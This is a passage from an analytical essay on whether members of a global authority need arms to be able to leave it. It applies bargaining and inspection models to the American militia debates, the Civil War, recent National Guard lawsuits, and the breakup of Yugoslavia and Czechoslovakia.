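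A member that wants to keep the ability to leave should therefore have enough arms when it joins, while the authority is still weak, and then keep them at that level. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength, because this removes the motive for a preventive attack. A member above its exit threshold can accept a ceiling on its arms and so reassure others at little loss to itself. If it accepts a ceiling below the threshold, it also gives up the protection its arms provided.

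### Room between the two thresholds

Let E be the exit threshold and K the catastrophe threshold, at which one member alone could cause the disaster. A middle ground requires

E < K,

so that a member can keep at least E but less than K.

Consider a mountainous country in an authority that has a monopoly of nuclear weapons but only a modest army. Forty thousand reservists with anti-tank missiles might make an occupation cost more than it was worth. No number of such reservists could destroy civilization, so there is plenty of room between E and K. (This assumes that the authority would not use its nuclear weapons on a departing member. If it would, the reservists might not deter it.)

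Suppose a small, flat country faces an authority with a large modern army. No conventional force the country could afford would hold out for a week, and its generals think it would need five nuclear warheads to deter an invasion. If one warhead is enough to cause the catastrophe, E is five and K is one, so any stock large enough to protect the country's exit is also large enough to cause the catastrophe. Allowing it two warheads as a compromise would be worse than allowing none or five, because the country could then cause the catastrophe but still could not leave.

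Even where E is below K, the gap between them must be wide enough for the other members to be sure that nobody has crossed it. Suppose E is 10 units of some weapon, K is 14, and a member could hide 5 units from inspectors. A member that declares 10 might have 15, which is above K. The gap must therefore be larger than the amount a member could hide plus the amount it could build before the others responded. Better inspections reduce the amount a member can hide, but they may also weaken its defences.

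### Inspections that reveal targets

Inspectors who count a member's missiles also learn where they are. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, with one state that might arm in secret and another that wants to be sure it doesn't. Inspections have to be thorough enough that cheating would probably be caught, but if they reveal too much, the inspecting state will do better by using what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race than by keeping the deal. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating.

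This resembles the condition E < K. A member that keeps arms under a global authority has to meet both conditions, and they interact. Suppose that inspectors' maps raise the centre's chance of defeating the member with more arms from 0.40 to 0.55 and cut the centre's losses from 60 to 50. The centre's expected gain then rises from −20 to +5, which puts the member below the exit threshold even though it has given up no weapons.

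Historical cases suggest that governments take the danger seriously. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how small their stocks of war material had become, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A member whose real strength was below its exit threshold would have the same motive for refusing inspections, so a refusal does not prove that it is hiding too many weapons.

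Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to organize his overthrow, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. This explanation is well supported, partly by recordings of Saddam's own meetings. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if openness had not threatened Saddam's security, inspections could have satisfied the United States and prevented the 2003 war. That is more doubtful, because proof that he had no weapons might not have satisfied a government that was already trying to remove him.

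Careful design can sometimes ease the problem. Early in the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later decided it could not accept them itself, and the eventual treaty was narrower. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the details of the others. Coe and Vaynman also observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less. That would favour letting members keep some arms, but it helps little if the first weapon is already above the catastrophe threshold.

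This problem would be awkward for a global authority, because the body that sends the inspectors might also command the army. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether a state was complying, but the state has to trust it to be impartial and competent. It may be hard to find a third party that a universal authority does not control.

### Reserves that look like preparation

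An army that can defend a port against the authority's troops may also be able to seize a neighbor's port. Other members can't easily tell which use a government intends, and may arm in response. Fearon accepts that such fears produce arms races, but argues that fear alone does not explain war, since frightened governments could still negotiate.

Negotiation is much harder if whoever moves first is likely to win. Suppose a member keeps its tanks in three depots and needs two weeks to man them. The centre might have an 80% chance of winning if it seized the depots at once, but a 30% chance if the member mobilized and struck first. By Fearon's condition, no peaceful division would be safe from attack if the two sides' combined costs of war were less than half the value of what they were disputing. Each side would be tempted to strike first, although both would prefer peace.

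Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. European leaders did not reason quite this way even in July 1914, when they greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first. Even a smaller advantage from attacking first leaves less room for a deal, so members have reason to prefer forces that can survive a surprise attack. The centre would gain less by moving quickly against scattered local units with their own weapons than against three depots. Scattered units would also be less useful for invading a neighbour.

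### Using the threat to leave

When an organization gets worse, its members can leave or they can complain and press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because leaders listen to people they might lose. But easy exit can weaken voice, for example if the parents who would have fought hardest to improve a state school move their children to a private one.

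If a member can really leave, the centre has a reason to treat it well enough that it stays. This is the main reply to the worry that armed members would keep breaking away. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as costly and lets an organization's leaders prevent it by changing their policy. In the model, taking part in decisions is also costly, but it wins members a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves.

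Suppose the authority wants a contribution worth 30 from a member. The member would lose 20 by leaving, and the authority would lose 100 if the member left. The authority does better to ask for 19, because the member would leave rather than contribute 30. The member's army keeps the demand this low. Without it, the member would also risk invasion if it left, so the authority could ask for the full 30 or more. Because nobody leaves or fights, an observer might wrongly conclude that the army was a waste of money.

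Unfortunately, the threat works just as well if 30 is the member's fair share of the cost of inspections. A member that can leave for 20 can refuse any burden above 20, and a government with an election coming may be tempted to try. The temptation is stronger if the authority is preventing a worldwide disaster, because a state that leaves will still enjoy much of the safety that the others pay for. If many members refused their fair share, the authority might be unable to pay for enough inspectors.

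Making exit more expensive makes it harder for a member to avoid paying its fair share by threatening to leave, but it also weakens the member's protection against unfair demands. If leaving cost 35, the member would pay its fair share of 30, but the authority could also overcharge it by nearly 5. The cost of leaving is the same whether a demand is fair or unfair. Fixed contributions and independent courts could help to separate the two, provided that the authority kept to the fixed amounts and obeyed the courts.

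Threats can also go wrong. A member may exaggerate its readiness to leave, and a council that has given way to several bluffs may resist the next threat, which might be real. Only members with enough arms to make a credible threat benefit from one. An authority that charges an armed member 19 instead of 30 still has to raise the other 11, most easily from members that cannot leave.

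## State militias as a check on central power in the American founding

In 1787 delegates from the American states met in Philadelphia to design a stronger central government. Each state already had a militia, a part-time force of citizens whom it could call out in an emergency. The delegates gave Congress much of the control over these forces but left the men, and whatever muskets they owned, at home in the states. Most people who argued about this arrangement wanted to know whether the states could resist a central government that overstepped its powers, not whether they could leave. But a state that tried to leave would have needed much the same thing, a force strong enough that the central government would lose more than it gained by coercing the state.

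### What each clause gave to whom

The Articles of Confederation had given the states a practical veto over any national army. A pseudonymous New York opponent of the Constitution explained in *Brutus, no. 9* (1788) that nine of the thirteen states had to agree before Congress could raise troops. Congress then had to ask the state legislatures to recruit the soldiers, and a legislature could withhold its share by doing nothing.

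The Constitution removed that veto and divided control of armed force as follows.

| Provision | Central government | States and people |
|---|---|---|
| Army clause | Congress may raise armies, voting money for at most two years at a time | No veto |
| Calling-forth clause | Congress may provide for calling out the militia to execute federal laws, suppress insurrections and repel invasions | Governors may still call it out for state emergencies |
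| Organizing clause | Congress may organize, arm and discipline the militia, and govern the part in federal service | States appoint the officers and train the men, by rules that Congress sets |
| Commander-in-chief clause | The president commands militia in federal service | Governors command it the rest of the time |
| Limits on states | Congress must consent before a state keeps troops in peacetime | A state may fight without consent if invaded or in imminent danger |
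| Second Amendment (1791) | Congress may not infringe the right to keep and bear arms | The right belongs to "the people" |

"Troops" meant full-time soldiers, and without them a state had to rely on farmers and tradesmen who might need weeks to assemble. The Second Amendment stopped Congress from taking citizens' guns but left it in charge of organizing and equipping the militia. In 1789 the Senate rejected a separate amendment that would have let each state arm its own militia whenever Congress failed to do so.

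### Disarmament by neglect

Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, thought that Congress's power to arm the militia was also a power to leave it unarmed. Patrick Henry pointed out at the *Virginia Ratifying Convention* (1788) that Congress "may or may not furnish" the weapons. If it did not, the states' right to appoint officers would be ridiculous, because the officers would command unarmed men.

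Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate who had walked out of the Philadelphia convention, argued in *Genuine Information* (1788) that Congress could stop organizing the militia without much protest, since citizens might be grateful to be spared the drills. If a state later tried to put its militia in order, Congress would treat the attempt as rebellion and send in its own troops. Martin had noticed that reconstitution is difficult because a state would start to rebuild its force only when it felt threatened, and by then rebuilding would itself look like a threat. He also claimed that some delegates had openly wanted the states to be at the mercy of the central government, but he opposed the Constitution and was describing a closed meeting.

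Another Anti-Federalist, writing as the Federal Farmer, expected Congress to be more selective. In *Federal Farmer, no. 3* (1787), he imagined it training a fifth or an eighth of the men, mostly young and without property, as what would in effect be an army, while everyone else became defenceless over twenty or thirty years. Brutus worried more about a standing army paid for by unlimited federal taxes than about the militia. He wrote in *Brutus 8* (1788) that a state whose wealth and force were both at the disposal of Congress would be about as independent as a man who had given away all his property and signed himself into service for life.

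Martin also saw that citizens who took up arms on their state's orders could be hanged, because the Constitution defines levying war against the United States as treason. In *Genuine Information X* (1788), he described an amendment he had wanted that would have applied the laws of war to such a conflict, but the convention did not adopt it. Although he was thinking of resistance to despotism, the amendment would also have protected the soldiers of a seceding state.

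### The Federalist replies

Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended the Constitution in newspaper essays called *The Federalist*. Hamilton's *The Federalist 28* (1787) argues that a union of states is harder to tyrannize than a single state. Citizens of a single state would have to rush to arms against a usurper without a plan, but in a union, state legislatures could detect the danger early, raise forces and coordinate with one another. A federal army that subdued one state would have to leave to fight the next, and the first would then rise again.

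Hamilton's *The Federalist 29* (1788) relies mainly on the states' power to appoint all militia officers, which he thought would always give the states the greater influence over the militia. He considered it "futile" to train every citizen properly and wanted a select corps of moderate size, which would make a large standing army unnecessary and could resist one if it existed. The Federal Farmer feared such a corps, and the two men disagreed about whom it would obey. Hamilton also mocked the idea that the government would march Virginia's militia hundreds of miles to subdue Massachusetts, although he thought it natural for neighbouring militias to help put down an insurrection.

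Neither essay answers Henry's point about weapons very well. Hamilton proposed assembling people once or twice a year to check that they were properly equipped, but Congress would decide what happened if they weren't.

### Madison's figures

Madison's *The Federalist 46* (1788) relies first on political checks. State officials could refuse to cooperate with an unpopular federal measure, and voters would be unlikely to keep electing people who were building an army to enslave them. Madison then considers what would happen if these checks failed. He estimates that no country can maintain a standing army larger than a hundredth of its population, which for the United States meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. That army would face a militia of nearly half a million, with "arms in their hands" and officers they had chosen. The militia would outnumber the army by about 17 or 20 to one.

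This assumes that all thirteen states fight on the same side. Half a million men divided equally among thirteen states is about 38,000 each, and Delaware, with roughly 1.5% of the population, would have had perhaps 7,500. The federal side could also grow, because Congress may call out the militia of the states that stay loyal. With a federal army of 30,000, the odds look like this:

| Who resists | Resisting militia | Federal side |
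|---|---|---|
| All thirteen states | 500,000 | 30,000 |
| One average state, the others neutral | 38,000 | 30,000 |
| Delaware, the others neutral | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| One average state, the other twelve helping the centre | 38,000 | 492,000 |
| Seven average states, the other six helping the centre | 269,000 | 261,000 |

If every state took a side, the resisters would need seven of the thirteen to have the larger force. Madison expected a federal encroachment to alarm every state at once, which is plausible if it threatens the states in general. A state that wants to leave may not get the same support, since the others may want it to stay.

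The figures also count every militiaman as equal to a regular soldier. If one regular were worth five militiamen, half a million militiamen would still be worth 100,000 regulars, but an average state's 38,000 would be worth fewer than 8,000. Many militiamen were also unarmed. In June 1788 Henry said, in *Virginia Ratifying Convention VII*, that Virginia had passed a series of laws to arm its militia completely and was still far from doing so. Madison's best evidence was the recent victory over Britain, but the Americans had won that war with their own regulars and a French army and fleet, and members of a universal authority could not call on an outside ally.

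Madison concludes that a federal government that depends on the people will not attempt tyranny, and that one that does not depend on them will lack their confidence, so the states will defeat it. He does not consider a government that has the confidence of most of the country but has lost that of one region. That case matters most for exit, and it arose within a few years.

### Two early tests

In 1791 Congress taxed whiskey, and many farmers in western Pennsylvania, who distilled their surplus grain, refused to pay. In July 1794 several hundred local men, many of them organized through their militia companies, attacked and burned the regional tax inspector's home. After a Supreme Court justice certified that the courts could not cope, as the law then required, President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militia from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia. The local militiamen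 had weapons and officers but no support from any state government, and resistance collapsed before Washington's force arrived.

South Carolina's government led the resistance in the nullification crisis of 1832–33. A state convention declared two federal tariffs void within the state and threatened secession if the federal government used force. The governor raised about 25,000 volunteers. President Andrew Jackson called armed disunion treason, reinforced the federal forts at Charleston and asked Congress for more power to enforce the tariff. No other state joined South Carolina. In March 1833 Congress passed Jackson's bill together with a gradual cut in tariffs, and South Carolina withdrew its nullification.

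South Carolina's volunteers may have helped the state get better terms in the nullification crisis. It's hard to tell how much, because many in Congress wanted lower tariffs anyway. The state stayed in the Union, so the crisis did not show whether it could have left.

### Secession in 1861

Between December 1860 and February 1861, seven southern states declared that they had left the Union. State forces seized federal forts and arsenals, mostly without a fight and sometimes before their state had formally seceded. The seizures partly solved the states' problem of getting weapons by giving them arms that the federal government had bought. The US Army had only about 16,000 men, mostly on the western frontier, so the federal government could do little at first. The army amounted to about 0.05 per cent of the population, far below Madison's ceiling of one per cent.

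In April Confederate guns bombarded Fort Sumter, in Charleston harbour, and President Lincoln called for 75,000 militia from the states that remained. Virginia, Arkansas, Tennessee and North Carolina seceded rather than help coerce the others. But the larger northern states supplied the men, and the federal government borrowed and conscripted on a scale that Madison had not imagined. By the spring of 1865 the Union army had about a million men on its rolls, more than 3% of the country's pre-war population. Hamilton's prediction about distance held up better, since the South's size made it slow and expensive to conquer, though not enough to make the North give up.

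Even together, the eleven seceding states, with nine million people, were below the coercion model's exit threshold. Their militias gave them time to raise armies, so the attempt to coerce them became a four-year war that killed at least 600,000 soldiers. If the states had had no forces of their own, the federal government would probably have stopped secession sooner and with far fewer deaths. The war is therefore evidence against the idea that some arms are always better than none for a member that wants to leave.

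The Supreme Court ruled against unilateral secession in *Texas v. White* in 1869, only after the Union had won the Civil War. The case began as a dispute over bonds that Texas had sold during the war. Texas could bring the suit only if it was still a state, and the Court held that it had never legally left. The Constitution has no clause on leaving, so in 1861 both sides could believe the law supported them. A clear right to exit might have made northerners less willing to fight, but nobody can know whether it would have.

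### Whom the militias protected

Hamilton and Madison described state governments organizing their people's resistance. In the South, this account left out much of the population. Congress's 1792 militia law enrolled only white men, and southern states used militiamen to patrol for people escaping slavery and to put down revolts. About 3.5 million of the nine million people in the Confederacy were enslaved. Enslaved people were the majority in South Carolina and Mississippi, and both states gave the defence of slavery as a reason for seceding.

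If the state militias had been strong enough to secure secession, they would have secured slavery too. Like a national nuclear arsenal, they protected whoever controlled them, and those people were a far greater danger to the enslaved than the central government was. Federal coercion ended slavery, although Lincoln had not gone to war for that purpose. A defender of armed exit could reply that one terrible cause does not discredit the means, just as a bad defendant does not discredit the right to a lawyer. This is fair, but the defender still needs a reason to expect that the members that use their arms to leave will mostly have better causes.

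State autonomy sometimes helped the enslaved as well. Several northern states passed laws that obstructed the capture of people who had escaped from slavery. These states relied on courts and uncooperative officials, the methods Madison had put first, and their militias played little part.

### Deudney's Philadelphian system

Daniel Deudney, whose case against a world sovereign draws on the same republican tradition, sees more promise in the early Union. His *The Philadelphian System* (1995) treats the United States from 1787 to 1861 as an example of "negarchy", an arrangement between anarchy and hierarchy. The Union lacked the monopoly of legitimate violence that would have made it a real state, and its members had too little autonomy to form a system of independent states. Deudney accepts that the Civil War ended this system but suggests that it may still be relevant to the European Union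 and to nuclear governance. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts this republican model with the view that only an authoritative world state can remove the danger of nuclear war.

The Philadelphian system lasted for more than seventy years, which is strong evidence that a union can work without disarming its members, but much weaker evidence about exit. The Union never settled whether a state could leave. When several states tried, it had to choose between letting them go and using force, so it stopped being a negarchy. A continent could survive seventy years of peace followed by a terrible war fought with muskets and cannon, but a world authority could not accept the same record if its members had nuclear weapons.

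### How the states lost control of the militia

Before the Civil War, states had already lost the argument over who decides whether an emergency justifies a federal call for militia. In 1812 Massachusetts judges advised that governors could decide for themselves, and the state withheld its militia from the war with Britain. As the Heritage Foundation's *Militia Clause* recounts, the Supreme Court gave the decision to the president alone in *Martin v. Mott* (1827).

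Congress gained control of the rest largely by paying for it. The Dick Act of 1903 gave the organized state militias, which became today's National Guard, federal arms and money if they met the standards of the regular army. The National Defense Act of 1916 increased the funding, required Guard members to swear an oath to the nation as well as to their state, and let the president draft them for service abroad. In colonial times, by contrast, militiamen had served only in defensive conflicts and within their own colony, according to a paper from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. From 1933, everyone who joined the Guard also joined a federal reserve force.

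In the 1980s some governors objected to sending their Guard units to train in Central America, and Congress limited their power to refuse. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously, reasoning that Guard members called to federal duty temporarily stop being state militia. The states' constitutional right to train the militia therefore did not apply. The Court noted that states could keep defence forces separate from the Guard, but the few that exist are small and lightly equipped.

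In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's Guard to keep nine black students from desegregating a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took the Guard into federal service and sent in army paratroopers, and the students attended. David Kopel's commentary *Federalist No. 46* argues that the threat of losing federal funds under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 did more than soldiers to end southern resistance to desegregation. A central authority that funds much of what its members do may seldom need to use force against them.

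The United States exceeded Madison's ceiling of one per cent of the population even in peacetime, between the Korean and Vietnam wars, though its active-duty force of about 1.3 million is now well below it. The Guard has only about 430,000 members, and the president can take command of them. Even if every Guard member sided with the states, federal troops would outnumber them by about three to one, whereas Madison expected the states to have an advantage of at least 17 to one.

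### Guard units in court, 2025–26

In June 2025 President Trump took 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. Governor Gavin Newsom objected and sued. A district judge ordered the president to return control of the Guard, but an appeals panel blocked that order and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), left courts very little power to question the president's reasons.

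In October 2025 the president federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard and sent Texas Guard members to Chicago. Hamilton had thought it absurd to imagine the federal government using one state's militia against the wishes of another. The government relied on a law that lets the president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The Supreme Court refused to let the deployment go ahead in an interim order, *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* (Goldsmith, 2025) explains that the Court read "regular forces" as probably meaning the regular military, so the president would have to show that the military could not execute the law.

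The same appeals panel reversed its position on California in October 2026, by two votes to one. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the majority found no organized uprising in Los Angeles and held that the president had violated Congress's power to call out the militia and California's rights under the Tenth Amendment. The government had tried to drop its appeal before the decision. Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the dissenting judge thought the panel should not have ruled because the government had tried to drop the appeal.

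The militia clauses still give a state some protection, but it now depends on judges to enforce them. This works only if the president obeys the judges, and he may have other legal routes to deploy troops. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the Illinois order did not expressly rule out using the Insurrection Act, a separate law on domestic use of the military, or a claim of inherent presidential power. Courts are also slow. California waited sixteen months for the appeals ruling, which came about ten months after the federalized troops were ordered to leave Los Angeles.

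## Yugoslavia's republican forces and the secessions of 1991

When Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia's communist leaders feared that their country would be next. In 1969 they set up the Territorial Defence, a part-time force of armed citizens, and gave each of the six republics its own branch. In 1991 Slovenia and Croatia declared independence, and what remained of their branches fought the federal army. The American states had lost most of their control over their militias long before then, so Yugoslavia is the best modern test of whether such forces help a member to leave.

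### How the Territorial Defence worked

Yugoslavia's planners did not expect the regular army, the Yugoslav People's Army, to stop a Soviet invasion by itself. Its tanks and aircraft would slow the invaders while the republics called up the Territorial Defence, which would then fight a long guerrilla war, much as Tito's Partisans had fought the Germans. According to *The military structure, strategy and tactics of the warring factions* (Bassiouni, 1994), the planners also thought that the army could not hold Belgrade. The republics therefore had to be able to fight without orders from the capital.

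Each republic organized, equipped and mobilized its own branch of the Territorial Defence and had its own headquarters. The federal General Staff kept strategic control, under a collective presidency with one member from each republic and province. Below the republics, towns and factories had their own units. Svete (2012), in *Manevrska struktura Narodne zaščite med strateškim konceptom in taktično realizacijo*, calls these in effect municipal armies. In the late 1980s the army redrew its military regions so that they no longer followed the republics' borders, and gained more authority over the Territorial Defence. But the republics kept their headquarters, and the local units stayed where they were.

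The Territorial Defence had rifles and some light anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons, but almost no tanks or combat aircraft. Much of its stock was German equipment from the Second World War or Soviet equipment that the army no longer wanted. Planners spread it among hundreds of depots so that people could reach it quickly.

The CIA's *Yugoslavia* (1991), an intelligence assessment written that March, estimated how many people each republic could put into its branch in a war.

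| Republic | Estimated wartime strength |
|---|---|
| Serbia | 300,000 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 200,000 |
| Croatia | 200,000 |
| Macedonia | 100,000 |
| Slovenia | 60,000 |
| Montenegro | 30,000 |

The total of 890,000 is about eight times the army's 110,000 ground troops. This is a smaller advantage than Madison claimed for the American militias, and the comparison has the same weakness as his, since the republics were not all on one side. The estimates also count people rather than weapons, and the army had taken most of the weapons in Slovenia and Croatia before the CIA made its estimates.

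### The order of 15 May 1990

In the spring of 1990 Slovenia and Croatia held their first multi-party elections, and the communists lost both. Demos, the coalition that won in Slovenia, wanted much more independence and had campaigned for a Slovenian army. On 15 May, the day before Demos formed its government, the headquarters of Slovenia's Territorial Defence ordered local units to move their weapons into Yugoslav army depots. Its commander, General Hočevar, was loyal to that army and said the purpose was safe storage.

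Some local officers did not believe him. According to Svete, 27 officers and their friends in the town of Slovenske Konjice signed a document demanding that the municipality keep its weapons. Several other municipalities also refused to hand theirs over. On 18 May Slovenia's presidency ordered a halt to the transfers. On 2 June Slovenian police raided a site at Gotenica to stop the army from removing the weapons of a brigade that protected the republic's leaders.

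Slovenia probably kept only about 15% of its weapons, though popular accounts often say it kept most of them. *Clandestine Blue Network*, from Slovenia's Institute of Contemporary History, puts the share at about 16%, or some 15,000 infantry weapons. Marijan's *Armija i Slovenija 1984.–1991. godine* reports the army's own estimate of 14.5%, or 12,753 weapons, along with 126 tonnes of ammunition. These figures imply original stocks of about 94,000 and 88,000 weapons respectively, so the two sides were evidently counting much the same thing.

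Other sources give higher figures. According to the CIA, Slovenian defence officials claimed to have lost only half their weapons. Bassiouni thought that the army had seized 40 to 60%. The officials had reason to exaggerate, because a republic that expects an attack wants to look well armed, and Bassiouni's range may rest on similar claims. Šteiner (2026), in *The Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection and the Beginnings of Resistance*, calls the transfer "only partially successful", which is true on either set of figures.

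If the lower figures are right, Slovenia had about one weapon for every four people it might call up. But it still had the people, most of whom had already served as conscripts in the federal army.

### A secret chain of command

The Slovenian government now had a force whose commander answered to Belgrade. Defence minister Janez Janša and interior minister Igor Bavčar responded by secretly building another chain of command. They gave the work to Tone Krkovič, a former Territorial Defence officer, and Vinko Beznik, who ran a police training centre.

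The ministers needed legal cover and found it in National Protection, an old home guard that watched over workplaces and neighbourhoods. It was the only armed organization over which the republic had full authority. They called their version the Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection, with "manoeuvre" meaning that it could operate anywhere in Slovenia. Krkovič chose regional commanders he trusted, and they chose municipal ones. Many local organizers knew only their immediate superior, and some soldiers did not know they were on the lists. Svete finds that even Slovenia's president, Milan Kučan, did not formally know of the project until mid-September.

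By the end of September the structure had a headquarters for the republic, 13 regional and 62 municipal ones. According to the *Clandestine Blue Network*, the structure planned to call up about 21,000 Territorial Defence soldiers, for whom it had basic weapons, and about 10,000 police. The police mattered greatly because they already answered to the republic and had lawful weapons, some of which they hid in secret depots.

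At the end of September 1990 the Slovenian assembly passed constitutional amendments 96 and 97, which put the Territorial Defence under the republic's command. The government replaced the force's commander, and on 4 October Krkovič handed the secret structure over to the new commander. On 2 October the federal presidency had tried to give command of the force to the army's regional headquarters in Zagreb, but the army could not enforce this without a fight and did not try. In December the army prepared to take over conscription in Slovenia by force, then called the operation off at the last moment for reasons that Marijan finds unclear.

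This is a rare documented case of preventive disarmament that was mostly carried out but never completed. The army removed about 85% of the weapons but left in place the people who knew how to use the rest, and gave them good reason to expect an attack. Demos might have wanted its own army anyway, so the order probably did more to hasten a break than to cause one. Slovenia rebuilt its forces in less than a year. By April 1991, according to Bassiouni, it had small arms for 40,000 soldiers and had reportedly spent $50 million on imported weapons.

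### Ten days in Slovenia

Slovenia declared independence on 25 June 1991 and took control of its border crossings. The federal government decided to retake them, partly because it needed the customs revenue. On 27 June the army sent out 1,990 soldiers with 122 armoured vehicles, accompanied by 361 federal police and 270 customs officers, according to Marijan. The army expected little resistance.

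Slovenian police and soldiers barricaded the roads and fired light anti-tank weapons at the vehicles that had to stop. They also cut off electricity, water and food to the federal army's barracks. These tactics trapped much of the federal force in Slovenia in small groups, among people who wanted it to leave.

Bassiouni counts 45 dead and 152 wounded in the Yugoslav army. Slovenian deaths are usually put at 19. About 7,900 of the roughly 25,000 troops the army deployed were captured or changed sides. After the European Community arranged a ceasefire, the federal presidency voted on 18 July to withdraw the army, and the last soldier left in October. The army left behind about 70% of the weapons and equipment it had in Slovenia, because the war in Croatia had cut the land routes.

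The CIA had expected any war to be long and bloody, but it also thought Slovenia and Croatia could resist well enough to force a political settlement, as Slovenia did.

### Croatia and Bosnia

The army disarmed Croatia's Territorial Defence more completely in May 1990, so Croatia built a new force around its police. By March 1991, according to the CIA, the force had at least 40,000 members and thousands of automatic weapons, some from Hungary. The army had nearly attacked it in January. Croatia avoided a clash by sending home some of the 20,000 reservists it had just called up, though it apparently kept their weapons.

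Croatia declared independence on the same day as Slovenia but faced a much larger war. By mid-July the army had moved about 70,000 troops there, in Bassiouni's estimate, and about 12,000 Serb irregulars fought beside them. In September Croatian forces surrounded 33 large garrisons and cut off their food, water and power. *Civil War*, a chapter by the political scientist Sabrina Ramet, describes how these garrisons surrendered one by one and handed over their equipment. A whole army corps later surrendered with its weapons. The American southern states had similarly armed themselves from federal arsenals in 1861. A global authority could deny its members this source of arms by not keeping its weapons on their territory.

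By October the fighting had killed or wounded about 20,000 Croatians, most of them civilians, according to Bassiouni. The Yugoslav army and its Serb allies held about 30% of the republic. Croatia recovered most of this land by force only in 1995, after building a much stronger army.

Croatia's Territorial Defence had recruited locally, so its units in Serb towns were largely Serb. When those towns rejected Croatian rule, they had their own trained men and a structure for organizing them, and the army supplied heavier weapons. One breakaway Serb region even had its own minister of territorial defence. Croatia shows that when a member's forces are scattered in local units, those units may follow their town or ethnic group rather than the member trying to leave.

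This problem was worse in Bosnia, where the population in the 1991 census was 44% Muslim, 31% Serb and 17% Croat, according to Ramet. Bosnia had many of Yugoslavia's arms factories and depots because its mountains had suited the Partisans. The army controlled the depots and let Serb forces take arms from them. In July 1991 the commander of Bosnia's own Territorial Defence mobilized police reservists in ten municipalities against the Bosnian government's orders.

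Bosnia declared independence in March 1992. On paper, its Territorial Defence had been more than three times the size of Slovenia's, with 200,000 members. When the Yugoslav army officially withdrew that May, it left its Bosnian Serb soldiers behind with their equipment, and they became the core of a Bosnian Serb army. The United Nations had banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia in September 1991, which hurt the side without an arsenal most. The war lasted until 1995 and killed about 100,000 people.

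### Did Slovenia's weapons make the difference?

Slovenia left Yugoslavia more easily than Croatia partly because Belgrade cared much less about keeping it. The 1981 census found only about 42,000 Serbs in Slovenia, roughly 2% of the population, compared with about 12% in Croatia. The difference in outcomes therefore can't be attributed only to Slovenia having kept some weapons when Croatia had not.

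According to Marijan, Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, and his ally Borisav Jović had favoured pushing Slovenia out of Yugoslavia since early 1990. In January 1991 Serbian and Slovenian delegations announced that Serbia respected Slovenia's wish to choose its own path, and that Slovenia recognized the Serbs' interest in living in one state. On 3 July, with the fighting barely over, Milošević's party declared that Serbia had "nothing against Slovenia's secession". By then he was pressing the army to concentrate on the parts of Croatia that Serbs claimed. Bassiouni thinks the army could easily have crushed the Slovenian forces if Belgrade had let it, and notes that it never used massed artillery.

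Many conscripts were also reluctant to fight. The army drew them from every republic, and the CIA had predicted that its discipline would collapse if it had to fight Slovenes or Croats. About 25,000 draftees deserted during the war in Croatia. Their reluctance helped the republics whether or not they were well armed, although conscripts have more reason to desert when they face armed resistance.

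For comparison, the Yugoslav army took most of the weapons with it when it left Macedonia in early 1992. In Kosovo, a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority, it had already seized the Territorial Defence's weapons in the 1980s.

| Member | Weapons when it tried to leave | What Belgrade wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Small arms for about 40,000 | Little | Left after ten days of fighting |
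| Macedonia | Very few | Little | Left without a war |
| Croatia | Police arms, imports, later captured stocks | The areas that Serbs claimed | Left, but lost about 30% of its land for several years |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Some, split among rival forces | Large parts of the republic | Left, but with a devastating war |
| Kosovo | Almost none | All of it | Under Serbian control until NATO intervened in 1999 |

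Macedonia's exit suggests that a member hardly needs weapons to leave if the centre has little interest in keeping it, although the army was already overstretched in Croatia by then. Kosovo's experience suggests that an unarmed member may be unable to leave when the centre wants to keep it. The table includes no well-armed member that Belgrade was determined to keep in its entirety, which would be the most relevant case for a global authority convinced that every departure is dangerous.

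Slovenia's weapons still seem to have mattered. Without them, some 2,000 soldiers could probably have occupied the border posts in a day, and Slovenia would have had to bargain with federal troops on its frontier. The weapons made coercion harder, and because the republic was worth little to Belgrade, even a modest increase in difficulty could be enough to let Slovenia leave. A force like Slovenia's might have been far too weak in Croatia.

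The republics also had outside help: they bought weapons abroad, and European governments mediated and later recognized their independence.

### Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union

Neither the Czech nor the Slovak republic had its own army when Czechoslovakia split peacefully on 1 January 1993. Their prime ministers, Václav Klaus and Vladimír Mečiar, negotiated the split after elections in June 1992. They divided most federal property, including much of the army's equipment, roughly two to one, in line with population. They did not hold a referendum, and polls suggested that most people in both republics would have preferred to stay together. Slovakia could leave without an army of its own because the Czech leaders were willing to let it go.

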